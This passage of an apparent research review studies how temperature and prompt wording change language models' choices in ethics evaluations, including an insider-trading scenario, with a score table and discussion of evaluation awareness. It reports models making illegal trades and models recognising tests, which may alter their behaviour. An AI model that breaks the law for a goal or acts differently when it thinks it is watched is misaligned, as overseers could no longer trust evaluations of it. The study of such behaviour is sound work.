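| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

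A model's score in one scenario did not predict its score in another. The rank correlation between scores in the chemical leak and financial service scenarios is about −0.6, and the correlations for the other two pairs are near 0.2 and −0.2. With nine models, chance would produce a correlation as far from zero as −0.6 about one time in ten, so the result does not establish that models scoring higher on the chemical leak tend to score lower on the financial service.

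By the same breakdown used in the factorial experiment, the scenario accounts for 53 per cent of the variation in the table, the model for 7 per cent, and their interaction, including chance, for 40 per cent. Knowing only the model therefore reveals very little about a score.

High scores reflect consistent choices, whether or not those choices are good. In the financial scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the details and Kimi K2.6 withheld them in 85 to 90 per cent of runs, yet their scores are nearly equal. Claude still chose to disclose the details after errors in the internal documents were revealed.

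The scores might also differ at another temperature. Six of the nine models had a decisiveness below 0.20 in the financial scenario. A model that discloses in 60 per cent of runs has a decisiveness of 0.04. If one token settled that choice, greedy decoding would raise the disclosure rate to 100 per cent and decisiveness to 1. The main experiment used only one temperature, so it cannot show whether the ranking of the models would stay the same at another.

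### When a model may know the test

Another weakness of the insider-trading scenario is that it has been public since November 2023, so later models could have learned it in training. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the law in it, but Libert and colleagues could not tell whether these models firmly reject insider trading or only recognise this test. The result should carry over to unfamiliar cases of insider trading if the models reject it, but may not if they only recognise the test.

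The new scenarios do not settle the question. Changing the wording shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices by up to 99 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by up to 97, so neither model was consistent on unfamiliar material. But insider trading is a crime, whereas both options in the new scenarios are morally defensible, and a model that consistently refuses to commit crimes could still be inconsistent on dilemmas. The models were also later versions. Only Llama 3.3 appears in both the temperature sweep and the main experiment. A better test would give the three original models an unpublished scenario with an equally clear offence.

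Even an unpublished scenario can look like a test to a model. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, and found that models may recognise many prompts in existing deception tests as evaluations.

It is less clear how much this recognition changes behaviour. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models refused more often when their replies showed they had recognised a test, but an obviously dangerous request could cause both. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which stated awareness of a test had only a limited effect.

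A model that recognises one test may miss another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of test recognition in 37 open models, and only one of the 15 correlations between these measures was statistically significant. General evidence that models recognise tests therefore cannot show that GPT-5 recognised the insider-trading scenario as a test.

If a model's training covered the scenario being tested, finding that temperature barely affects its behaviour there would tell us little about other situations. Training can make a model so likely to refuse in one familiar scenario that no ordinary temperature changes the result, while leaving it almost as likely to comply as to refuse in others.

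### Older models and their successors

Most of the models in these studies have successors. The temperature sweep used DeepSeek V3.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5, while the main experiment in the same paper used DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, and Anthropic has released Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The teacher study used even older models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Baichuan2-7B, which dates from 2023.

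Neither study's temperature sweep covers the strongest models of late 2026. Outside researchers cannot run a temperature sweep on GPT-6 Astra because it does not accept a temperature setting, but they can measure how it behaves at its fixed setting. DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 235B have open weights, so other researchers can check the largest temperature effects. They can also run the same sweep on newer open-weight models.

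It is hard to predict whether newer models will respond more or less to temperature, because more post-training could weaken its effect while longer reasoning could strengthen it.

There is better evidence that sensitivity to wording persists across models and scenarios than that sensitivity to temperature does. In the insider-trading scenario, rewording the text shifted the results of the four older models that sometimes broke the law by 49 to 89 percentage points. In the new scenarios, which were tested on nine mostly different models, the largest shift for each model was between 46 and 99 points. The 48-point temperature effect comes from one model in one scenario.

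Future models may also resemble one another more closely. In the smaller group that Kim and colleagues studied, when both models in a pair were wrong, two models one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. If the same holds for ethical behaviour, a result from one strong model will generalise better to the others, but a fault in one will be more likely to affect them all.

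### What one model can establish

One model is enough to show that something can happen. DeepSeek V3.1 made more illegal trades at a temperature of 0.6 than at 0, and the difference was far too large to put down to chance. This disproves the claim that temperature never matters much, however later models behave. In the teacher study, a small Llama model gave fewer harmful replies at $T = 1$ than at $T = 0$. This is a counterexample to the idea that lower temperatures are always safer, but the change was smaller and so more likely to be due to chance.

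Conclusions about mechanisms can also generalise, because they do not depend on which models researchers tested. The softmax formula applies to any model whose software uses it to sample tokens. If a single token determines the verdict and everything else stays the same, raising or lowering the temperature cannot change which verdict is most likely. Researchers still have to check whether a particular decision meets those conditions, and decisions by an agent that writes at length before acting often do not.

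Estimates of the average effect are much less reliable. The temperature ranges for the six models in the sweep were about 48 (DeepSeek), 28 and 17 percentage points, with the other three close to zero, which gives an average of about 16 points. Leaving out DeepSeek lowers the average to 9, and adding a second model like it would raise the average to 20. Even if the six models were a random sample, a rough 95 per cent interval for the average across all models would run from zero to about 36 points.

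Rankings are harder to generalise because they depend on comparing such averages. To show that training matters more than temperature in models generally, researchers would need to measure both effects in the same broad sample of models and scenarios. They would also need enough independent models to show that their choice of models did not cause the difference.
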